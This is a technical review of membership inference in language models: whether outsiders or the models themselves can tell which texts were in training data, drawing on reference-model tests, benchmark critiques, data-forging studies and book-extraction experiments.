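A model's size limits what its weights can reveal. Morris and colleagues prove that a model can't memorise more about independent training texts in total than its weights can hold. They mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At their estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or just under 2 bits per document if each document has 1,000 tokens. By a standard result in computer science, a record of membership that accepts every member and wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of non-members needs at least $\log_2(1/f)$ bits per member. With 2 bits per member, $f$ is at least a quarter,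 so even if the model used its entire capacity to record which documents it was trained on, it would wrongly identify about one in four new documents as training data.

Real models divide their capacity unevenly among their training texts, so they may hold good evidence about the few they have memorised. But Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for a membership test to be reliable on the average text.

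### The best possible test

In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived the best membership test for an observer with the weights and unlimited computing power. They had image classifiers in mind, but the derivation doesn't depend on images.

They start with a pool of examples $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, each of which enters the training data with probability $\lambda$. Write $m_i = 1$ if example $i$ is in the training data and $m_i = 0$ if it isn't. Training is partly random, so the same data can lead to different weights. They assume that the probability of ending up with weights $\theta$ is

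$$P(\theta \mid z_1,\ldots,z_n,m_1,\ldots,m_n) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)\Big),$$

where $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ and $T$, the "temperature", sets how random training is. Weights that fit the training data well are more probable than weights that fit it badly, and the preference is stronger when $T$ is low.

Now hold all the other examples fixed and compare two cases, one with $z_1$ in the training data and one without. The terms for the other examples appear in both cases and cancel. The ratio of the two probabilities is

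$$\frac{P(\theta \mid z_1 \text{ in})}{P(\theta \mid z_1 \text{ out})} = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,z_1)/T}}{\text{average of } e^{-\ell(\theta',z_1)/T} \text{ over models } \theta' \text{ trained without } z_1}.$$

The denominator is there because the probabilities of all possible weights must add up to one. Writing it as $e^{-\tau(z_1)/T}$ and applying Bayes' rule gives

$$P(z_1 \text{ in} \mid \theta) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\tau(z_1)-\ell(\theta,z_1)}{T} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

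An observer who doesn't know what else was in the training data has to average this over the possibilities.

The weights enter the formula only through the loss on $z_1$, so an observer who knows this loss and the threshold $\tau(z_1)$ would gain nothing from also seeing the weights. The threshold measures how easy the text would have been for a model that had never seen it. It is a kind of average of the losses that models trained without the example would have on it, with extra weight on the models that find it easy. If the actual loss equals the threshold, the observer should still believe that the text is a member with probability $\lambda$. A higher temperature also moves the probability toward $\lambda$, because more randomness in training hides the influence of any single example.

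### A baseline that the model doesn't have

This invented example has three texts, each with a 50% chance of being in the training data, and a temperature of 0.1 on the scale of the loss per token.

| Invented text | Loss | Threshold | (Threshold − loss) / T | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Recipe | 1.2 | 1.0 | −2 | 12% |
| Experimental poem | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3 | 95% |

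The thresholds suggest that the poem was a training text and that the licence and the recipe were not. The poem is hard to predict, but easier than it would have been if the model had not been trained on it. The licence is no easier to predict than any licence would be. Judging by loss alone would give the opposite result for all three texts.

The starting probability matters too. If only one in ten candidate texts were members of the training set, the poem's 95 per cent would drop to 69 per cent. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), which reviews tests on classifiers, treats one in ten as favourable to the test in many real settings.

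A model that judges whether it was trained on a text has access, at best, to its own loss on that text. The threshold for deciding whether that loss indicates exposure depends on the models that the same training would have produced without the text, and training does not compute it. An outsider can estimate the threshold with reference models, as in the study by Banaei and colleagues, and may therefore be able to judge what a model was trained on better than the model itself can.

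The model could partly correct for this. It has trained on many licences and may have learned that they are easy to predict, so it could discount that ease, as people do when they notice why a sentence reads smoothly. But this gives a threshold for licences in general, not for the one in question, and an outsider can estimate the same threshold by measuring the model's loss on other licences.

A text-specific threshold helps more when texts differ more. In a simulation with random points in 2,000 dimensions, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that separate thresholds distinguished members from non-members clearly better than a single one. They then trained 30 extra classifiers to estimate a threshold for each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Accuracy rose only from 77.1 to 77.6 per cent, because the estimated thresholds were nearly all the same. Separate thresholds probably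 help more with texts, since a list of consecutive numbers is far easier to predict than a poem.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't establish the baseline for a large commercial model either, because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to retrain the model even if they did. The usual substitute is to measure how often a test wrongly accepts texts known to be new, but this can badly underestimate the error rate for a particular text. Suppose that models trained without a certain text have a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on randomness in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that accepts any text with a loss below 0.5 would make no mistakes on the other unseen texts, but it would wrongly accept this one half the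 time. A model that judged whether it had trained on a text by how easily it could predict it would make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues describe a way to build the baseline in advance. A publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before putting it online, and later ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss on each. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank among the lowest, so the chance that it is in the lowest thousand is at most one in a million. The unused numbers take the place of reference models. The same method would also fairly test a model's own claims, because a model asked to pick the real number from a set of decoys couldn't rely on style, fame or subject, although it could still rely on loss.

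### What the loss leaves out

The result that the loss is sufficient depends on the assumed distribution of the weights. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out that this distribution fits a special training procedure, in which developers add scaled random noise at each step and shrink the step size towards zero. Developers normally use some form of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of steps on small batches of data and doesn't shrink the step size to zero. Suri and colleagues show that the probability of the final weights then also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around them. Two models can therefore have the same loss on a text without being equally likely to have trained on it, so the best test needs access to the weights.

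They built such a test. It first computes the gradient of the loss on an example, which gives the direction in which a training step on that example would push each weight. It then multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the weights move. The result estimates how far the example would shift the weights, given that the rest of the data holds them in place. The final score combines the size of this shift, its alignment with the pull of the other training data, and the loss itself. (Two further terms made almost no difference.)

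| AUC | Shopping records | Odd or even digits | Photos of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Loss with reference models | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.578 |
| Inverse-Hessian test | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.594 |

The test beat a strong competitor on two of the three datasets without any of the 127 reference models that the competitor had for each target. On a smaller set of shopping records, the size and alignment of the shift alone gave an AUC of 0.779, and adding the loss raised it only to 0.791.

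The comparison isn't entirely even, because the inverse-Hessian test requires knowledge of every other training example and does much worse without it. To check whether this knowledge alone explained the test's success, Suri and colleagues ran tests that used only the loss with the same information. The best of these reached 0.737 on the smaller set of shopping records, so access to the weights did seem to help.

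It is much less clear whether the same would hold for a language model. The network for shopping records had about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian had about 500 million entries. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries. Approximations avoid storing the matrix, but Suri and colleagues still think the test requires too much computation for most settings. Their derivation also assumes that training has settled near a minimum of the loss, which is doubtful for a language model trained on most of its data only once or a few times. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports another test that uses the weights and outperforms earlier ones on three benchmarks when the observer has no extra knowledge of the training data or procedure. These results make it likely that weights contain some evidence of membership beyond the loss, though nobody knows how much.

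### From the weights to an answer

Even if the weights contain the evidence, the model may be unable to use it. The weights transform activations from layer to layer as the model reads a question, but they are never part of its input. Computing a gradient takes a second pass backwards through the network, which developers run during training, not when the model answers questions. The inverse-Hessian test needs many more such computations. An ordinary answer therefore doesn't involve the quantities that gave Suri and colleagues their advantage.

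The loss is easier for the network to access. The network could in principle compare its prediction at each position with the token it receives at the next, and keep a running estimate of how predictable the text has been. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do this and whether the estimate influences their answers.

Whatever its architecture, a model also can't provide more information about its training data than its weights and prompt contain, because its answer depends only on those and on random choices made in sampling. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and get the same answer, so any information the model can provide is also available to that person. The model's only possible advantage is that it may get the information with less work, and this applies only if the rules forbid the person from querying the model and copying its answer.

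### Completing a text that was removed

Whether a text counts as part of the training data depends on how close a copy has to be. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that this matters even for someone who controls the data. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 of these 50-token sequences.

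Next they deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new model still completed up to about 40 per cent of the sequences word for word. The strictest filter they tried deleted any 50-token stretch of the data that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and a model trained on the remaining data still completed about 1 per cent.

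For every surviving sequence they searched for in the original data, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates that had escaped the exact filter, often because of a small difference. Under the strictest filter, most of the surviving text followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing an unpredictable passage without having trained on something close to it. Word-for-word completion of an unpredictable passage is therefore still good evidence that the model trained on some version of it, but poor evidence that it trained on that exact string.

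They also produced the effect on purpose, using texts too recent for the models to have seen and making up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens (words and word pieces) in every copy of a social-media post with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original post word for word. It's not obvious what the right answer would be if someone asked this model whether it had seen the post, because the copies together contained every part of the post many times, but no single copy contained all of it.

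The completion test also gives outside researchers an advantage over the model. A researcher can show the model the opening of a passage and withhold the rest. When the model is asked about the whole passage, the ending is already in its prompt, so it could copy the ending if it tested itself by continuing from the opening.

Loss-based tests have a similar problem with near-duplicates. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often mistake close neighbours of a training example for members. They conclude that such tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which of them was in the training data.

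Texts that are not copies of a work can also make it hard to tell whether a model was trained on that work. Zhang and colleagues note that publishing a text changes what other people write. A newspaper article may be missing from the training data while quotations from it and replies to it are included. This also makes the threshold of Sablayrolles and colleagues ambiguous, because "a model that never saw the text" could mean a model trained without *Moby-Dick* or one trained without its reviews and study guides as well. Removing those too would make the novel harder to predict, so the threshold would be higher and the same loss would count as stronger evidence of exposure. Either definition is reasonable, but a claim to have read the book has to specify which one it uses.

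### Different data, same weights

A more radical objection is that two different sets of training data could produce exactly the same weights. If only one set contained a particular text, the two models would still give the same answers to every question. A confident answer about whether they had been trained on that text would therefore be false for one of them. The answer also wouldn't be grounded by Lindsey's standard, since removing the text would have left it unchanged.

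In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that training with or without a particular example can produce the same weights, so the weights alone may not show whether it was used. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 0 and 4. One can therefore take the record of a training run, replace every batch that contains the example with another that has nearly the same effect, and produce a record of the same model being trained without it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies this idea to membership tests, proposing that a company accused of training on an item could use such a record to show that it might have obtained almost the same model without it.

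Repeating a training step on the same data can produce slightly different weights, because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared this rounding error with the error from substituting other data. When every example in a batch was a substitute, the error was usually at least 10,000 times larger than the rounding error, and at least 100 times larger in the least precise number format, so an auditor could easily detect it.

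Replacing one example in a large batch was harder to detect. In the least precise format, replacing one of 100 examples sometimes produced an error no larger than rounding error. This case is closer to language model training, where a short document is a tiny part of its batch. But Suliman and colleagues tested networks with fewer than 6 million weights, and found that the error varied greatly with the example and the stage of training.

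Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) approach the same question mathematically in *The Measure of Deception*. They prove that, under certain conditions, the volume of the set of examples whose gradients match a given gradient to within $\epsilon$ has an upper bound that shrinks like $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 20, making the match ten times closer shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion. An example drawn at random would then almost never work as a substitute. The proof treats data as continuous, so it doesn't carry over directly to text, where substitutes can also be near-copies that differ by a comma.

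These findings weaken the objection but don't remove it. Because other training data could have produced the same weights, neither the model nor anyone studying it can be certain that a particular text was included. How strongly the weights count as evidence depends on how probable they would be with and without that text, and alternative data that would almost never occur by chance barely affects this comparison. Near-copies of a text do occur, however, and the weights may not show which version the model was trained on.

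## What outsiders can measure from loss, copy counts and reproduced text

Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can compute its loss on a text in a single pass through the network, and most published membership tests start from that loss. Other tests give the model the opening of a text and check how much of the rest it produces. Neither kind of test involves asking the model whether it has seen the text, so both provide a baseline for its answers to that question, which add nothing if they are no more accurate than the tests.

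### Corrections to the loss

Write $L_\theta(x)$ for a model's loss on a text $x$. Besides the loss itself, three scores appear in most comparisons, and for each of them a lower value counts as evidence of exposure:

$$\text{Reference} = L_\theta(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x), \qquad \text{Zlib} = \frac{L_\theta(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}, \qquad \text{Min-K\%} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

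The reference score subtracts the loss of a second model on the same text, to correct for how easy the text is in general. The zlib score makes this correction with less compute, by dividing the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression. Min-K% averages the loss over only the K per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. An unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words, such as an unusual surname, and training on the text should make those words more probable. If four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their average loss is 1.04, but Min-K% with K = 50 averages only the two tokens at 1/4 and gives 1.39.

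*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the model's entropy from the loss, giving $L_\theta(x) - \lambda H_\theta(x)$. The entropy $H_\theta(x)$ is the expected loss if each next token followed the model's probabilities. A low loss is better evidence of exposure where many continuations were plausible than on a software licence, where the model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation at most positions. The correction raised the average AUC by up to 3.5 per cent over earlier scores, but some of the tests used WikiMIA, a benchmark with a serious flaw.

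### Test sets that give the answer away

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five scores on Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They used the Pile's held-out portion to compare members with non-members from the same sources. For the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the AUC over the whole collection was 0.513 for the loss and 0.558 for the reference score. Computer code was the main exception, with AUCs of up to 0.69 for this model.

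Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for these poor results. First, the models trained on a huge corpus only about once, so each text may have left little trace. Second, the non-members overlapped with the training data. Those from Wikipedia and arXiv shared, on average, over 30 per cent of their seven-item sequences with it. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20 per cent, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. The model and the members were the same, so the improvement came from choosing non-members less like the training data.

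Other studies had reported much better results, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that those results were poor evidence that the tests could detect training data. In the WikiMIA benchmark, the members are passages from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members come from pages written after the start of 2023. A rule based only on the dates mentioned in a passage, with no access to a model, identified 52 per cent of the members while wrongly accepting 5 per cent of the non-members. The best published test identified 43 per cent at the same error rate, and a classifier based only on word counts identified 95 per cent.

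On BookMIA, which compares well-known older books with books from 2023 or later, the word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.914 and the best published test had 0.880. Even a one-month gap between members and non-members left clues. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference whose deadline fell in March. Blind classifiers beat the published tests on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined. A model answering questions about the same passages could also do well just by detecting how old they were.

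*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes such clues by using Pythia, whose training data EleutherAI shuffled, so that texts from before and after any point in training are of the same kind. Wang and colleagues took the model after 97,000 steps, near the end of its first pass through the data, and treated texts from before that point as members and later texts as non-members. Classifiers that looked only at the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the two groups don't differ. Six published membership tests, run on five models with up to 2.8 billion weights, had AUCs of at most 0.513, and none was significantly above chance.

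### What a good baseline adds

The randomised pairs of Banaei and colleagues give more precise figures because they include 4,832 documents that the model was trained on exactly once and as many partners that it was never trained on. Their experiment also happens to test the entropy correction, since one of their scores is the same as Ke and colleagues' score with $\lambda = 1$, except that it counts every occurrence of a repeated word.

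| Score | What the observer needs besides the tested model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nothing | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | Nothing | 0.527 |
| Loss minus entropy | Nothing | 0.566 |
| Reference score | The model as published before this training stage | 0.603 |
| Reference score | A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
| Reference score | The same model trained without the documents | 0.767 |

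The entropy correction helps, but much less than a good reference model does. Like Min-K%, the correction depends only on the text and the model's predictions, so a model could in principle compute it while processing the text.

Even an AUC of 0.767 is of little use for deciding whether a single document was in the training data. With a threshold that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of non-members, the best reference model identified only 3.8 per cent of members. If one candidate document in 500 were a member, more than 99 per cent of the documents that passed the threshold would be false alarms. With a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues identified 52 per cent of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5 per cent of arXiv papers.

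Training on a group of documents is easier to detect than training on a single one. With 13 matched pairs and the best reference model, a statistical test would detect training on the group about four times out of five. An outsider can therefore check a claim that a model was trained on a journalist's collected articles more easily than a claim that it was trained on one of them, provided that comparable articles outside the training data exist. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official version of the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

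More reference models might help further. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on ordinary web text. For each test they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of these models had therefore trained on any given text, so comparing the two groups showed what loss to expect with and without exposure. They then checked which group's losses the tested model's loss resembled more. This comes close to the theoretically optimal test, which needs a separate baseline for every text.

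For models that trained once on a normal amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by size. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent. Repeating the training data made much more difference. When a model with 140 million weights trained on its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Given these figures, if a model's own answers seemed to identify ordinary texts it had trained on once with an AUC of 0.9, the first thing to suspect would be the test set.

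### One sentence, two corpora

People usually want to know about texts that are already on the web, some in many copies. Nik Khah studied how the loss varies with the number of copies, using OLMo 2 and Pythia because both have public training corpora. A public index gives the number of exact matches for a sentence in each corpus. This is a minimum for the number of copies, because copies with different formatting aren't counted.

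Most of the sentences come from the middle of six classic novels, among them *Moby-Dick* and *Dracula*, and typically have tens of copies in the OLMo 2 corpus. Another twelve are famous lines from novels, *Hamlet*, the Gettysburg Address and similar sources, with a median of 1,192 copies. To make most of the non-members, Nik Khah replaced one word of a real sentence with a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house", and checked that the corpus didn't contain the result. The check showed that two of the twelve altered famous lines were versions people had already written.

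With OLMo 2 1B, the loss test had an AUC of 0.60 on the ordinary sentences. The AUC didn't rise with the number of copies. It was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, and these differences are within the margin of error. On the famous lines, the AUC was 0.83, but there were so few of them that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.98.

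Even the 0.60 may not reflect memory. Nik Khah compared 92 of the ordinary sentences with their altered versions. The original had the lower loss in at least 92 per cent of pairs at every model size, typically by about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each of the original's tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average. If memory were the cause, the gap should be wider for sentences with more copies, but up to 999 copies it was the same within the margin of error. More likely, a novelist's own word fits the sentence better than a substitute, so a model that has learned English well gives it a higher probability.

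A test that chose the version with the lower loss would be right on more than nine in ten of these pairs, but it would mostly be measuring word choice. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a single exposure lowered the loss by 0.022 nats per token, about one eighteenth of the gap between Nik Khah's original and altered sentences. Quizzes that ask a model to pick out the original from altered versions have the same weakness.

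The choice of non-members also affected the result for famous lines. When Nik Khah replaced the altered versions with plain modern sentences written for the study, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, though the model and the famous lines stayed the same. With only twelve lines, the size of the increase is uncertain, and so is its cause. The modern sentences may have been easier to distinguish because their style differs, or the altered lines may have been harder because they keep most of the famous wording.

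To avoid comparing different sentences at all, Nik Khah gave the same 747 sentences to a model from each family. For a sentence $s$ with $n_{\text{OLMo}}$ copies in one corpus and $n_{\text{Pile}}$ in the other, let

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{OLMo}}(s) - L_{\text{Pythia}}(s), \qquad \Delta C = \log(1+n_{\text{OLMo}}) - \log(1+n_{\text{Pile}}).$$

If exposure lowers the loss, sentences that are relatively common in the OLMo 2 corpus should be relatively easy for OLMo 2, so $\Delta L$ should fall as $\Delta C$ rises. The effects of a sentence's style, quality and length cancel out as long as both models respond to them in the same way. The method works only if copy counts differ between the two corpora, and the rank correlation between the two counts was only 0.15.

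However, the loss difference may also depend on the author. OLMo 2 might have a lower loss on Melville than Pythia does because of other nineteenth-century prose in its corpus, and *Moby-Dick* also happens to be relatively common there. Nik Khah therefore compared sentences only within the same novel, by subtracting each novel's average from both exposure and the loss difference. The rank correlation was −0.084 for the pair of models with about 7 billion weights and −0.065 for the pair with about 13 billion. Random shuffling produced a correlation at least as strong 1.6 per cent of the time for the smaller pair and 6.7 per cent for the larger. Exposure therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the loss difference.

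Comparing the six novels as wholes gave correlations of −0.94 and −0.49, but these are not strong evidence of memory. The correlation was weaker for the larger models, which normally memorise more, and with only six novels it could easily reflect how well each model family handles a particular author.

### Faint or famous

The loss test works well on sentences with thousands of copies, but a literary sentence with that many copies is famous, and famous sentences are common in both corpora, which makes it hard to repeat the comparison with them. All twelve famous lines were more common in the OLMo 2 corpus than in the Pile, and the ratio between the two counts varied only about sixfold, compared with 27-fold for the ordinary sentences. So there was no famous line that one model had seen often and the other rarely. A famous line may be easy to predict because of its many exact copies, but also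 because of misquotations, parodies and discussions, or because it is memorably phrased, and the loss can't separate these causes. In Nik Khah's data, the effect of exposure is therefore either faint or inseparable from the effects of fame.

The result covers English prose from six novels, twelve famous lines, and models with up to 13 billion weights. Nik Khah had to round the weights of the largest models to 8 bits to fit them on one graphics card. Rounding adds noise, which could explain why the correlation was weaker at that size.

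One result suggests that larger models may differ. All the OLMo 2 models were trained on the same famous lines, so the lines' fame stayed constant as the models' capacity to memorise them grew. The gap in loss between these lines and their altered versions rose from 0.55 nats per token at 1 billion weights to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion, a larger increase than for any group of ordinary sentences. When Nik Khah pooled the famous and ordinary pairs, the gap increased with the number of copies at 13 billion weights (a correlation of 0.206) but not at the smaller sizes. This evidence is thin because it depends on twelve lines and a single model, but the trace may be stronger in today's much larger models.

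Nik Khah also suggested separating exposure from fame directly by inserting new texts into a training run, and Banaei and colleagues published such an experiment a month later. Besides the papers they inserted once, they inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 nats per token at 32. With the best reference model and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, they identified 6 per cent of the papers inserted once, 14 per cent of those inserted twice, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times. None of these papers was famous, so exposure alone can leave a strong trace.

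Timing probably explains part of why 32 copies had such a large effect when hundreds of copies made no visible difference to sentences from novels. Banaei and colleagues inserted their papers during the last 50 billion tokens of training, whereas most copies of a novel are scattered through the trillions of tokens before that. Even within this final stage, papers inserted in the first 4,000 steps kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. The number of copies in a corpus is therefore only a rough guide to how much effect a text still has on the finished model.

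### Getting the text back out

Someone who sees only a model's written output can't compute a loss, but can still test whether the model reproduces a text. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* gives the model the first half of a passage and usually samples 50 continuations. It then computes each continuation's coverage, which is the share of words in the true ending that belong to runs of some minimum length also found in the continuation. If the true ending has 200 words and shares two long enough runs with the continuation, one of 12 words and one of 8, the coverage is 10 per cent. The method then combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest.

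On BookMIA, versions of this test had AUCs of up to 0.93 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct, hardly better than the 0.914 of the word-counting classifier, which used no language model. The paper acknowledges the problem with dates and introduces a harder test set, which compares old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-4o, the coverage score fell from 0.83 on a set with different articles to 0.55 on this one. For the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, it was 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the loss, so sampled text can sometimes be more informative than the loss. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) later applied several output-only tests, including one based on continuations, to six models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the tests had AUCs of about 0.5.

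Sampling shows only what a model already tends to write. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) go further by training a copy of the model to reconstruct the candidate texts. The copy receives the opening of each text and writes several continuations. Each continuation is compared with the true ending and a set of endings from other texts, and its reward depends on how close the best match is. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded continuations more likely. This training mainly strengthens existing abilities, so texts from the original training data should become easier to reconstruct than new ones. After training, the researchers sample from the copy again and measure the overlap with the true endings.

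Several of the researchers' test sets separate members from non-members by date, which makes the scores hard to interpret. In their most convincing experiment, they randomly divided a collection of olympiad mathematics problems, fine-tuned a model on one part, and tried to tell the parts apart. Reconstruction had an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.595 for sampling without the extra training and 0.537 for the loss. The improvement over sampling supports their view that the weights contain more evidence than a model's ordinary outputs reveal. But the reference score reached 0.703 without changing any weights, so a good baseline could already detect most of the evidence. Reconstruction had a clearer advantage on paraphrases of the problems, where it reached 0.685 and the reference score only 0.601.

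Their highest score, 0.984, came from a different kind of task, in which the researchers fine-tuned a model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a set of problems and used solutions to the same problems by Google's Gemini as the non-members. A model that had only learned DeepSeek's style would also tend to reproduce its solutions more closely, so the score doesn't show that the test can identify particular texts.

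Whole books provide much stronger evidence. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several companies have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

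$$p = \prod_{i=51}^{100} f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

They counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because it requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token. Even at 90 per cent per token, the model would produce all 50 tokens only once in about 200 attempts.

Most models had memorised little of most books. The clearest exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts covered 91 per cent of the book. Given only the first few words, the model could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel also in the Books3 collection, the figure was 0.4 per cent. On average, the model had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3, so the average is a poor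 guide to how much it had memorised of any particular book.

Cooper and colleagues also tested books that a model couldn't have memorised. In a novel from 2025, only copyright notices and popular quotations came anywhere near the threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could reproduce text from only four small areas of the book, which contained widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

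Testing for reproduced text therefore avoids part of the problem with fame. Fame may explain why a model was trained on many copies of a novel, but it can't make 50 tokens from the middle of a chapter guessable if they aren't quoted elsewhere. Reproduction still doesn't establish where the model got the text, as the quotations in Coates's book show.

### Recognition without recall

A test can identify a text as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly. Even for the easiest of those 713, the model would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of producing the right 50 tokens.

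The two results are compatible because recognition can work at a much higher loss than recall, so a model that can't continue a text may still have trained on it. Apart from a small adjustment for how the continuation is sampled, the probability of reproducing 50 tokens is $e^{-50L}$, where $L$ is the average loss on them. Reaching the 0.1 per cent threshold requires a loss of about 0.14. Recognition with a reference model requires only that the loss be lower than it would have been without exposure. For example, the invented poem has a loss of 3.0, and a model that hadn't trained on it would have had about 3.3. A good test could give 95 per cent confidence that the poem was in the training data, although the model would reproduce a 50-token stretch of it only once in about $10^{65}$ attempts.

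An outsider can run all of these tests, but sampling 50 continuations takes far more computation than answering yes or no, and training reference models or a copy that reconstructs texts takes more still. The definition by Song and colleagues allows the outsider no more computation than the model uses, so the model's answer has to beat only scores that take a single pass. In the experiment of Banaei and colleagues, the best such score had an AUC of 0.566 at separating documents that a model had seen once from equally difficult ones that it hadn't, so an answer could beat it without being very accurate. The answer would have to be far more accurate to beat a single-pass score for a page of the first Harry Potter novel, because one pass through Llama 3.1 70B is usually enough to show that the model can reproduce the page.

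## What models say when asked whether they have seen a text

Someone who sees only a model's written output can ask it whether a text was in its training data. Source Library's *Did the AI Read This?* (2026), an AI-assisted research note with a five-page preprint, describes a survey of this kind on rare books. The library, which holds digital copies of pre-modern and multilingual works, wanted to know how many of its 16,871 machine-readable volumes were new to AI models. It questioned two small commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, about a random sample of 1,000 volumes. For each book, it asked whether the model had encountered that specific book in training ("yes", "no" or "unsure") and reminded the model that knowing of a book is different from having seen its text. It also asked for a sentence from the opening in the original language, or the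 word "unknown".

When asked whether it had seen a text, Gemini almost always answered "yes". It made up 680 characters of plausible opening text for a Latin treatise by Cornelius Drebbel, printed in Hamburg in 1621. Haiku said it didn't know how the treatise began, and it generally answered "no" or "unsure" about obscure titles.

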